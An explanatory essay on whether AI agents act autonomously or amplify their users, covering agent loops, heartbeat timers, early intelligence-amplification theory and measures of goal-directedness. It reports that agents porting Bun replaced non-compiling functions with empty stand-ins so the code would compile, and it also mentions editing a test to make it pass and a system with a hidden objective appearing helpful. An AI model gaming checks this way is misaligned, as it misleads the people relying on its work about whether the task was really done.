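# Whether AI agents are autonomous or bounded by their prompts: amplified and artificial intelligence

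## What the dispute is about, and how an AI agent works

An AI agent is a system in which ordinary software runs a language model (a neural network that continues text) in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching files, running programs or sending email. Programmers were the first large group to use agents. Software engineering makes up nearly half of the actions sampled in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use agents built on its models.

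Some people hold that AI agents act on their own and call them autonomous, while others hold that agents only extend what a person asked for. The technology investor Balaji Srinivasan gives the second view as a slogan in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*: "AI is amplified intelligence, not artificial intelligence." The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) reach a related but more careful conclusion in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They grant that agents store goals and break them into sub-goals, but deny them full autonomy because their behaviour remains "ultimately grounded in a human-written prompt".

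In an invented but fairly ordinary case, a programmer maintains the invoicing software of an online shop. One of its automatic tests starts failing, so she asks a coding agent, in one sentence, to repair the program, and goes to lunch. Forty minutes later the test passes. By then the agent has read about twenty files, found that two parts of the program round sales tax differently, chosen one rule for the whole shop, replaced an outdated library and added two tests. Nobody told it which rounding rule to keep, and the rule determines whether some customers pay a cent more.

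Forty minutes is a long run by everyday standards. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn (the time from when the agent starts work on a user's message until it stops) lasted about 45 seconds. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, according to Anthropic. Someone who believes in autonomy can cite the forty minutes and the rounding rule, while someone who believes in amplification can cite the sentence at the start, without which nothing would have happened, and the programmer who still has to read the changes before she adds them to the shop. Both have the facts right, so they must disagree about how to interpret them, and that depends partly on how an agent works.

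### From text to action

A language model takes a text and produces a continuation. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. The network then computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. The network's developers set its internal numbers by training it on a very large body of text. They then train it further on examples and on attempts at tasks, so that it is likely to continue a question with an answer, and a request for repairs with a first step towards making them. The process does not start on its own. Millière and Buckner remark that continual next-word completion lacks the "impetus of rational agency".

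The prompt is the text that the model continues. The user's words are usually a small part of it, although in everyday speech "prompt" means only what the user typed. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, builds a prompt. Codex starts with a system message, standing instructions and a list of tools. It then adds rules about which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, any instructions that the user keeps on file, and a short description of the folder in which the agent is working. The user's message goes last. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. System ranks highest, followed by developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier output). The role doesn't reliably show who wrote a message. For example, Codex gives the description of the working folder the "user" role,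 although software writes it.

A language model outputs only text, so an ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, has to turn that text into action. The harness offers the model a set of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its inputs (for a search tool, the words to look for). When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. When the model outputs a message to the user, such as a question or a report of success, the harness stops and returns control to the user.

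The model behind Codex does not keep the conversation between calls. As Bolin explains, the harness sends the whole history again with every call, so the prompt grows until it approaches the context window, the largest amount of text the model can handle in one call. The harness then replaces the history with a shorter substitute, which in an early version of Codex was a summary written by the model itself. On a long job, an agent may therefore be working from its own account of what the person wanted.

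A model connected to tools is not necessarily an agent in the sense most developers use. In a December 2024 guide, Anthropic distinguished workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A workflow for the invoicing shop might always run the test, fetch the file named by the test and propose an edit to that file. An agent might also look at the refund code, which the workflow would never have done because nobody had written that step.

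### One run, step by step

To simplify, suppose the lunchtime repair involves a single fault. The failing test checks an order of three items at €0.99 each, with 19% sales tax. The test expects a total of €3.53, but the program returns €3.54.

1. The harness assembles the prompt, puts the programmer's sentence at the end and calls the model. The model outputs a request to run the test.
2. The harness runs it and adds the result: expected 3.53, received 3.54. On the second call, the model outputs a request to search the program for code that rounds tax.
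3. The search turns up two places. The invoice code rounds the tax on each item (€0.19 three times, or €0.57), while the refund code rounds once, on the sum (€0.56). On the third call, the model outputs a short passage of reasoning, to the effect that invoices and refunds should agree, and a request to change the invoice code so that it too rounds once.
4. The permission rules allow edits in this folder, so the harness makes the change and adds a confirmation. On the fourth call, the model outputs a request to run the test again.
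5. The test passes and the harness adds that result. On the fifth call, the model outputs a message to the programmer describing the repair. Since the output contains no further tool request, the loop stops.

If the harness works as Codex does, the prompt for that fifth call has fifteen pieces. The programmer typed one of them that day.

| Pieces of the prompt | Number | Where the text came from |
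|---|---|---|
| System message | 1 | The company that runs the model |
| Standing instructions, list of tools, permission rules | 3 | The developers of the harness |
| Instructions kept on file for this project | 1 | The user, perhaps months earlier |
| Description of the working folder | 1 | The harness, automatically |
| The sentence asking for a repair | 1 | The user, that day |
| Tool requests, with the reasoning before them | 4 | The model |
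| Results of those requests | 4 | The tools |

The rounding rule entered at step 3, in text that the model produced. The programmer's sentence did not determine the rule, since editing the test to expect €3.54 would also have made it pass, and a different model (or the same one on another day) might have done that. But people also contributed to the rule by writing the test and the refund code, and the model's developers trained it to look for this kind of consistency, or at least to produce text that reads as if the model does. It is natural to say that the agent "chose" the rule, and hard to write about agents without such verbs. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which reports two weeks of testing agents in a live laboratory setting, uses them only as shorthand for observable behaviour, with no claim about intentions or inner states. "Chose" can be read that way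 here too.

A real forty-minute repair differs from this one mostly in having more rounds. In *Designing agentic loops*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes coding agents as "brute force tools" that, given a clear goal, run the code, correct errors and experiment until something works. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

### Runs that start without a new message

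In the example, a person's message starts the agent, but the harness can also start it. A heartbeat is a timer in the harness that runs an agent at intervals when nobody has written to it. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people install on their own machines and use through chat apps, made the feature familiar. According to *Heartbeat*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the timer fires every thirty minutes by default (every hour under some account settings). The harness then sends the model a fixed text where a user's message would go, instructing it to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. If nothing on the list needs attention, the model returns a set acknowledgement, which the harness discards. If the checklist is blank, the harness skips the run to save the cost of a call. If the file does not exist, the run goes ahead and, according to the documentation, "the model decides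 what to do".

Other products have similar timers. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes an agent whose user picks an interval of at least a minute and writes the wake-up prompt beforehand.

So a heartbeat run has a prompt like any other, but no person writes it at the time. The developers of OpenClaw wrote the wake-up text, and the owner left the timer on. The owner may have written the checklist, but the agent can also rewrite it if the owner asks or if a standing line in its prompt suggests it. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, and the harness fed those files back into the prompt on later turns. Such an agent could in principle write itself a list of tasks, wake every half hour and work through the list for days, but Shapira and colleagues almost never saw this. People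 started most of the agents' actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. Faulty timers may explain part of this, because scheduled jobs often failed to run, but the researchers saw no such self-directed pattern after repairing the setup either.

An agent can also write another agent's prompt, because any chat message, email or file it sends reaches the other as text in its prompt. The agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, read one another's posts in this way. An agent's first instructions can also come from another agent. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by the Northeastern University group behind several of the agents in the same study, lists one called Flux that got its initial setup through conversation with another agent, Ash, rather than from a person. (The agents or their collaborators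 wrote these introductions, so they give little detail.) A person had set up Ash, but anyone looking for the human instruction behind something Flux does may have to trace it back through another agent's output, and that instruction may have been about something else.

### In the loop and on the loop

Human supervision of a run is called "human in the loop" when an action takes effect only after a person has approved it or contributed to it. It is called "human on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

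Claude Code allows both. By default it asks the user to approve each action, which puts the user in the loop, so the invoicing repair would have stalled once the programmer left her desk. Users can also switch the approvals off and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that new users tend to approve each step, while experienced users more often let the agent run but also interrupt it more, which suggests that at least some of them keep watching.

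The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" apply to particular actions, not whole systems. The programmer at lunch is neither in the loop nor on it while the agent edits files. But if no change can reach the shop until she has read it, she is in the loop for the release. Saying that an agent works "with a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative without saying which actions the human must approve.

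### Three questions in one dispute

Srinivasan argues only briefly for the term "amplified intelligence". He writes that today's AI is "not truly independent of you", that it cannot set complex goals or properly check its own output, and that the smarter the user is, the smarter the AI is. These claims bear on different questions.

One sense of autonomy is how far a system works unattended. Researchers can measure this by counting minutes, steps, and how often a person intervenes. When Anthropic reports that Claude Code is "working autonomously for longer", it is describing elapsed time, not where the goals came from.

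Whose goals an agent serves is a separate question from how long it can run unattended. Millière and Buckner are concerned with goals when they trace an agent's behaviour back to a human-written prompt. A longer run would not answer their argument, because an agent could work for a month without further instructions and still be pursuing what somebody typed on the first day.

The dispute is also about whether the intelligence in the result is the person's or the machine's. This is the main difference between "amplified" and "artificial" intelligence. In the invoicing case, the question is who should get the credit, or the blame, for noticing that invoices and refunds didn't match.

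Whether a system works unattended, whose goals it serves and whose skill it uses are separate questions. A backup script may run every night for ten years with nobody watching, but it serves its author's purpose and relies on its author's skill. An accountant also works unattended and for a client's ends, but the skill is the accountant's own. Someone who pastes a difficult integral into a chat window and gets the right solution half a minute later has hardly left the machine alone, but has done none of the mathematics. An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email is serving goals other than its owner's, whether it has been running for a minute or a week.

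## Amplified intelligence and artificial intelligence

Srinivasan's slogan treats amplified and artificial intelligence as alternatives. The idea of amplifying intelligence with machines goes back to texts from 1956, 1960 and 1962, none of which distinguishes between the two quite as he does.

### Solving a problem as selecting an answer

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) wanted machines that could solve problems too hard for any human, especially social and economic ones. He did not expect much from looking for cleverer people, since intelligence tests had found very few with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He pointed out that the Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but that physical power increased greatly only when Watt's steam engine let people use energy that was not their own. An engine is a power amplifier because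 a little muscle controls a lot of power from elsewhere.

To do the same for intelligence, Ashby had to say what was being amplified. He declined to define intelligence and started from the fact that people have problems and want answers. Answers are easy to produce. A child who scribbles for long enough will eventually write a correct equation, and Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out one particular equation, in a suitable code, over a hundred thousand times a second. But the child writes false equations just as readily, until she learns some mathematics and stops writing them. She becomes less productive and more selective. On this view, solving a problem means selecting an answer from a set of possibilities.

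Selection can be measured in bits. Choosing one option out of 2ⁿ is a selection of n bits, so choosing between two options is a selection of one bit. In Ashby's example, a man needs a plumber, knows only Brown and Green, and chooses Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of about 15.6 bits. They selected the same plumber from different sets, and his one-bit choice determined which number she looked for.

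Ashby anticipated an objection that resembles the argument from the prompt. The objection is that a device can do no more than its designer, because it can select only what he made it to select. He replied that a medieval engineer could have proved in the same way that no machine gives out more work than a man puts in. A factory stoker keeps every wheel turning without breaking the law of conservation of energy, because his muscles only move the coal and the coal supplies the energy that drives the wheels. Selection can also work in two stages, as when a gardener picks a sieve and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil.

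He also had a working example, the homeostat, a machine made of four interconnected boxes, each with a needle. Whenever any needle was not steady in the centre, the machine tried new internal settings until they all were. Ashby had specified the goal and supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, but he had not worked out which would succeed.

An invented example illustrates such a division of labour in numbers. A furniture maker wants a new glue, and her supplier can include or leave out each of twenty ingredients, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible recipes. She answers five yes-or-no questions about what she needs, such as whether the glue must hold under water or dry clear. Her answers pick out one of 2⁵, or 32, sets of criteria. A machine then tests recipes until it finds the best one for her criteria. She has made a 5-bit selection and the machine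 a 20-bit one.

Suppose each of her answers rules out half of the recipes. Together they leave 32,768, and finding the best of those takes another 15 bits. She hasn't really picked out those 32,768 herself, because she doesn't know which mixtures hold under water. So the machine has done at least three quarters of the selecting. But if she changes one answer, it may end up with an entirely different recipe. Bits only count the alternatives a choice rules out, so a choice worth few bits can still matter a great deal.

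Whether this is practical depends on how long the search takes. At one recipe a second, the machine would need about twelve days to test them all. If it could test each ingredient separately, forty tests would be enough. Ashby thought this was the most powerful way to shorten a search, and he hoped, without much evidence, that social and economic problems could often be split into parts that can be tested separately.

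An amplifier of this kind can do most of the selecting, and Ashby expected a good one to show more intelligence than its designer. Most people would call such a machine artificial intelligence. So does the editor of a later reprint of Ashby's paper, who remarks that AI researchers commonly use the process Ashby describes. The same machine can be called an amplifier because somebody else sets the criterion, and artificial intelligence because it does so much of the selecting.

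For AI agents, the arithmetic is only an aid to thinking. Counting bits requires a list of alternatives, and nobody has a list of all the repairs an agent could have made to the invoicing program, or of everything the programmer might have asked for instead.

### A partnership for the time being

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, kept the two apart. He proposed a close partnership in which people set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and judge results, while the computer does the routine work. When he tracked his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed several hours of calculation to make six experiments comparable, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

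Licklider distinguished this partnership from two other arrangements. In a "mechanically extended man", the person supplies the initiative, the direction and the criterion, and the machine only extends an arm or an eye. In "humanly extended machines", engineers tried to automate everything, failed, and left people the remaining jobs. Someone who spends the day approving an agent's requests is arguably closer to this second arrangement than to a partnership.

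Licklider wrote that people would set the goals, "of course, at least in the early years". He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and claimed only a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. People who cite him in support of amplification are therefore citing a claim about a period of history, whose end he left open.

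### The person and the tools together

Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He imagined an architect working at a large screen with a computer, which he called a "clerk". The architect tries out a building on a hillside, and the computer calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window.

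Engelbart credited Ashby with the term "intelligence amplifier" and at first rejected it, because he did not plan to make people more intelligent. He accepted it after deciding that the amplified intelligence belongs to a whole system of a trained person, language, tools and methods. To show how much depends on the tools, he tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. The writing was slower and less precise, and he suggested that a civilisation with nothing better would have kept different records and argued less carefully on paper. He remarked that, in this sense, people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries.

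The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) contrasts this integrated system with Licklider's picture of two organisms living together. In a partnership one partner may outgrow the other, but on Engelbart's account the computer is part of a system that includes the person. An AI agent alone, like the pencil, would then be neither amplified nor unamplified.

### The port of Bun

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a program he created to run and package JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He wanted to switch because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he estimated that a small team would need a full year to translate them. Agents running on Anthropic's model Claude took eleven days, from 4 to 14 May 2026, and wrote about 1,300 lines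 a minute at their fastest.

Sumner chose the job and the method, which was to translate everything at once and as literally as possible. He had learned from porting another program by hand that piecemeal translation creates a lot of temporary code. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, had it write up the results as a guide, and read the guide himself. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. The work ran as a series of about fifty automated loops, in which one copy of Claude wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.

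Sumner then watched the agents work and had to step in several times. About two minutes into the full run, they began undoing one another's work with commands that reset shared files, so he had the instructions changed to forbid this. Later, when he asked them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to explain their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and after a few hours the problem went away.

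He judged success by Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks. They were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the Rust and Zig versions. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and on 14 May the tests passed on all six kinds of machine that Bun supports.

Nearly all of this comes from Sumner, who works for Anthropic (it bought Bun in December 2025) and so has an interest in making Claude look good. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* goes through the same account step by step, and reports that the first full draft took two days of running and that none of it compiled. Willison (2026) found that his own copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than any official release, which is some independent evidence that the rewrite is in use. But it doesn't show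 how the engineer and the agents divided the work.

The agents evidently did most of the selecting, on any plausible division of it between them and Sumner. Even if each line of Zig had required only one yes-or-no decision, the translation would have taken over half a million bits of selection. To make that many decisions in eleven days, a person working alone would have had to make one every 1.8 seconds without sleeping. Sumner made far fewer decisions, and his were about what the agents' decisions should achieve.

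### Three tests of amplification

The early texts suggest three tests for whether a particular machine is amplifying a particular person, though they don't offer one themselves. The removal test is whether the result would vanish without the person. The skill test is whether its quality varies with the person's skill. The criterion test is who chose what counts as success. The tests give mixed answers when applied to four cases.

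| Case | Would the result vanish without the person? | Does quality vary with the person's skill? | Who chose the criterion of success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes | Not in the arithmetic, but in knowing which sum to do | The user picks the sum, and arithmetic fixes the right answer |
| Chess engine | A person has to set it up, but two engines can then play all night | Not if the user just copies its moves | The rules of chess, which programmers built in |
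| Coding assistant (the invoicing repair) | Yes, unless a timer or another program starts it | Probably, above all in checking the result | The programmer and whoever wrote the test, though the agent chose the rounding rule |
| Port of Bun | Yes, and probably also if he had left halfway | Probably, but nobody has repeated it with a less skilled engineer | Sumner and the people who wrote Bun's tests |

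The removal test is the easiest to pass and establishes the least. A commissioned portrait would not exist without the customer, but that doesn't make the painter's skill an amplified form of the customer's. The test is more informative if we also ask when the person could leave. The owner of a chess engine can go home once the match has started. If Sumner had gone home after two minutes, the agents would probably have kept wrecking one another's files.

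The chess engine does worst on the skill test. A beginner who copies its moves plays exactly as well as a grandmaster who copies them, so the beginner's understanding of chess contributes nothing. The engine amplifies the beginner's power to win, but it would be odd to call that amplified chess skill. A grandmaster who uses the same engine to prepare an opening still needs her own skill, because she has to know which lines are worth analyzing and which of the engine's suggestions she could handle in a game.

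The criterion test comes closest to what Ashby and Licklider had in mind, and it favours the amplification view in most present-day uses of agents. But people rarely state a criterion completely. Sumner's criterion was "Get it to compile", and the empty stand-ins met it. He wanted something else, and he got it because he was still there to notice the problem. In the invoicing case, the criterion was to make the failing test pass, and the agent had to settle a question about customers' money that the programmer did not know she had left open.

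### Do results depend on the user's skill?

Srinivasan's claim that a smarter user gets a smarter AI amounts to saying that present systems pass the skill test. An (2025) defends the claim at length in *AI as Cognitive Amplifier*. He trains companies' employees to use AI tools, and reports that when people in a session receive the same task, the quality of their results tracks their knowledge of the subject "almost perfectly", while skill at writing prompts matters much less. Experts frame the problem better, spot plausible errors and give helpful corrections. Novices tend to accept the first answer or push the model towards what they already believe, and its answers shift to match.

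The mechanism is believable, but the evidence is weak. It comes from An, who observed about 580 people while training them between 2023 and 2025. He reports average performance gains of 45% for technical experts, 35% for middle managers and 20% for general employees, but does not explain how he measured performance. He had no control group and acknowledges that his observations cannot support causal claims.

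There is also a gap between the observation and the word "amplifier". Experts generally do better work than novices with or without a tool, so their results would be better even if the tool added the same amount to everyone's. Suppose an expert goes from 80 points to 90 with an AI tool and a novice from 40 to 60. The results still track expertise, but the tool did more for the novice. An amplifier in An's sense has to give more to those who bring more. His percentages point that way, if one trusts them. He also cites an experiment from 2022 in which novices did about as well as experts at simple classification with AI help, while experts did better where the task needed knowledge of the field. That suggests the answer varies from task to task. (Whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone is a different comparison.)

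An also mentions a proposed measure of augmentation, the ratio of the machine's share of the cognitive work to the person's. For the furniture maker's glue, counting in bits, it would be 20 to 5, or 4. If the machine does everything, the ratio is undefined because the person's share is zero, and An concludes that amplification needs a human contribution. That is true, but the ratio also rises as the human contribution shrinks, so it is highest just before the system stops needing a person. Enormous amplification is therefore a poor reason to doubt that AI can work without people.

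### Amplification as something to build

Other defenders of amplification focus more on what AI should become than on what it is. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that technologists, managers and entrepreneurs put too much emphasis on automating what people already do and too little on helping them do new things. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) makes a similar complaint about researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that grew partly out of Engelbart's work, and calls for incentives that reward practical impact.

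An economist and a computer scientist, Unger and Narayanan (2026), give the most developed recent version in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but deny that the technology inherently leads to it. They ask for "white box agents", which would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that people could intervene during a task as well as judge the result. To build them, developers would need records of how lawyers, doctors or scientists reach their results. Programming already has such records because public code repositories preserve each project's history. They also want agents to respond quickly, because working with a colleague who leaves the room for twenty minutes after every question is at best delegation.

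To make the point about visibility, Unger and Narayanan imagine that open-source software had never existed and that developers had trained coding agents to output finished programs in machine code, which people cannot read. These agents might be just as capable as today's, but they think programmers would find them dystopian because the agents would replace programmers instead of amplifying them. If that is right, amplification depends partly on whether the person can follow and change the work. Sumner could do both, since the agents wrote Rust that he could read.

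This programme gives the slogan only limited support. Unger and Narayanan call their view a minority position and say that most AI research is heading towards automation. They describe an amplified intelligence that engineers would have to build deliberately, whereas Srinivasan says that AI is already amplified intelligence.

Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI*, an essay by a product manager and a university professor, argues that AI is by its nature an extension of human intelligence. According to the essay, language already contains structures of human understanding, and language models learn and extend those structures. It argues that models produce fluent falsehoods because they extend patterns within text, whereas people correct their beliefs against experience. On this view, the builders of AI cannot hand over their responsibility to it.

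The intelligence extended here belongs to the countless people whose writing went into the training data. The user may have contributed none of it, so the essay could be right even if a particular user's skill makes no difference. It is also hard to see why getting language from other people should settle the matter, since children do the same. The contrast with experience is less sharp for agents than for a model that only writes text. In the invoicing repair, the agent changed the program because a test had failed. A test result is a limited kind of experience, but it comes from outside the model and can prove it wrong. Employers are responsible for much of what their employees do, but no one takes this to mean that employees have no intelligence of their own.

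### A use or a kind of system?

One reply to the slogan is that "amplified intelligence" describes how a system is used, not what kind of system it is. This follows from Engelbart's view that what is amplified includes the person. The consultant Mark Neely (2026), in *Centaur or reverse centaur (Asterisk)*, applies the idea using a distinction by the writer Cory Doctorow. In a "centaur" arrangement, the person is in charge and the machine extends what she can do. In a "reverse centaur", the person serves the machine by checking its output and fixing its mistakes. Neely's example of a centaur is a small team in Bowling Green, Kentucky, which had a model sort 8,000 answers to a survey of residents, far more than the team could have read. He thinks many companies advertise centaurs but build reverse centaurs, in which a person reviews a queue of outputs. He gives no figures for this, but the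 distinction doesn't depend on how common each arrangement is. Licklider drew a similar distinction in 1960 between a partnership and a humanly extended machine.

The same model and harness can be in either arrangement. Suppose customer complaints now start the agent in the invoicing example automatically, and the programmer only approves its repairs. The software is the same, but it extends her much less than before, and she partly extends it. Defenders of the slogan could answer that the agent now amplifies the shop owner's intelligence, since it still serves his purposes, but then the term no longer refers to anyone's skill. The owner may know nothing about tax or programming, and the agent extends his ability to get things done, as hiring a second programmer would.

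## What makes a system an agent

Developers call a language model an "agent" when they run it in a loop with tools. Philosophers, and some computer scientists, use the word for anything that can act in pursuit of goals, and they disagree about what that requires. A thermostat meets their loosest definition, while no existing computer program meets their strictest. Four cases help to compare the definitions: a thermostat that turns on the heater when a room falls below 20°C, a bacterium that swims towards sugar, a chess engine, and the coding agent that repaired the invoicing software over lunch.

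### Sensing and acting

The computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave a widely used definition in *Intelligent Agents* (1995). In the weak sense, an agent is a system that works without direct intervention, responds to changes around it, takes the initiative in pursuing goals, and communicates with people or other agents. In the stronger sense, its designers also describe or build it using mental concepts such as belief and intention.

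A year later Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, defined an autonomous agent as a system that senses and acts on the environment it is in, over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and so affects what it will sense later. They accepted that a thermostat and a bacterium both qualify. A payroll program does not, because its output normally doesn't affect its next input, and it runs once and then waits until someone calls it again.

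A single call to a language model resembles the payroll program. In a harness, though, each output affects the next prompt, so the coding agent is an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition for as long as it runs. The definition also requires an agent to pursue "its own agenda," but that requirement can't be demanding if a thermostat meets it.

Such an easy definition is not very useful for comparing a thermostat with a person. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) therefore treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree. An agent represents its surroundings, has goals, forms expectations, decides, plans, learns from surprises, and does all this more or less independently. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities. A sponge larva can swim towards light, dodge threats and settle on a reef, but cannot plan, and a robot vacuum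 cleaner that learns the layout of a room has a similarly limited profile. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call either one an agent, as long as its limits are kept in mind.

Today's AI agents have higher profiles, but users still set most of their goals and leave them to work out sub-goals and plans. Chai and Railton point out that people and other animals also revise their end goals, which makes them more flexible.

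### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes how an observer can predict what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires, and expecting it to act rationally given them. He calls this taking the intentional stance, and considers it justified whenever it helps to predict what the system will do.

A chess engine is the standard example. Its opponent can't follow its calculations, but can predict that it will recapture a queen by assuming it "wants" to win. This stance also predicts what a thermostat will do, but adds nothing, because the rule "switches on below 20°C" already predicts everything it does.

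The coding agent is closer to the chess engine. Nobody can predict its edits from the billions of numbers in the network, but someone who assumes it is trying to make the test pass can predict them quite well. The stance also helps identify a system's goal. The agents porting Bun wrote empty stand-ins, which an observer could have predicted by assuming they were trying to get the code to compile, but not by assuming they were trying to produce a working program.

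MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They start with a possible goal and a family of predictors. Each predictor assumes that the system pursues the goal with a certain level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. They find the predictor that best fits the system's behaviour, and then subtract what a purely random guess would achieve. For a single decision between n options, the formula comes to:

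G = the maximum, over predictors q, of the average of [ln q(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

Here d is the option the system takes, s is the situation it observes, and q(d | s) is the probability the predictor gave to that option. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together.

Suppose a coding agent handles 100 failing tests. The program is wrong in half the cases, and the test is wrong in the other half. The agent can edit either one each time, and it edits the faulty one in 90 of the 100 cases. If its goal is to repair whatever is faulty, the best predictor gives a 90% probability to its editing the faulty one.

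- The predictor's average is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325.
- A random guess gets ln 0.5 = −0.693.
- The difference is 0.368, or about 0.37 nats.

A nat is a unit of information like Ashby's bit, but it uses natural logarithms, so one bit is about 0.69 nats. An agent that always edited the faulty part would score 0.69, the maximum with two options. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

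The score measures how much evidence the behaviour gives of a goal, so an agent that edited the wrong part 90 times would also score 0.37, because the goal predicts its behaviour equally well in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative sign. Ten decisions of this kind in one run would score 3.7, although no single decision would be more goal-directed. Easy goals score lower. In a small simulated grid, the score of a system that moved perfectly fell as the researchers enlarged the area it had to reach, because success became weaker evidence that it was aiming for anything.

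The score also depends heavily on which goal one tests. An agent that always edits the program, whether or not it is faulty, scores zero for the goal of repairing faults and the maximum of 0.69 for the goal of changing the program. Any system that behaves without randomness gets the maximum for some goal about its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues doubt that measuring a language model against the text it outputs would reveal much. They also note that for a system that follows instructions, the goal tested has to include the instruction. Otherwise an agent that does exactly what each of a thousand users wants would appear to have no particular goal.

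### Effort towards a given goal

Computing this score requires running many alternative policies in the system's environment, and may be impractical for anything large. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took a different approach. They defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and separated it from ability with a ratio:

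GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it any number of times, but every measurement contains some error. Suppose, for illustration, that random towers average 15 cm and that a model's measuring skill, tested separately, would allow an average of 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

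The researchers ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In the other tasks, the models had to divide up to five blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, first on paper and then by building them. During building, the environment sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or inserted a distracting Wikipedia passage. The last task combined all of this with unknown block heights.

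Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Even the best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information, though the gap was too small to be certain. The models often took too few measurements. Most could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. A model's score was fairly consistent across the tasks, which suggests that the score partly reflects the model itself, not only the block tasks.

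These were small tasks and models from early 2025. The researchers also left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, because these models often invented the environment's replies. So the results are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The definition also takes the goal as given, so an agent could get a perfect score without ever setting a goal. A high score therefore would not count against the view that agents only extend what people ask for.

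Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, likewise separate agency from intelligence. They consider a system more agentic the more it keeps the same preferences across tasks, makes assumptions instead of asking for clarification, and persists after setbacks. They propose measuring these tendencies from the network's internal activity and adjusting them with "sliders", but have not yet tested this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason for examining internal activity: a system with the wrong objective may still be helpful because being helpful serves that objective.

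### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

Even a simple object can seem to have a goal. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does so as well as anything could, and an observer could describe it as trying to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule linking what it observes to what it does, if its actions had different effects on the world. This definition excludes the rock, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. It includes a firm that sets prices to maximise profit, because the firm would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

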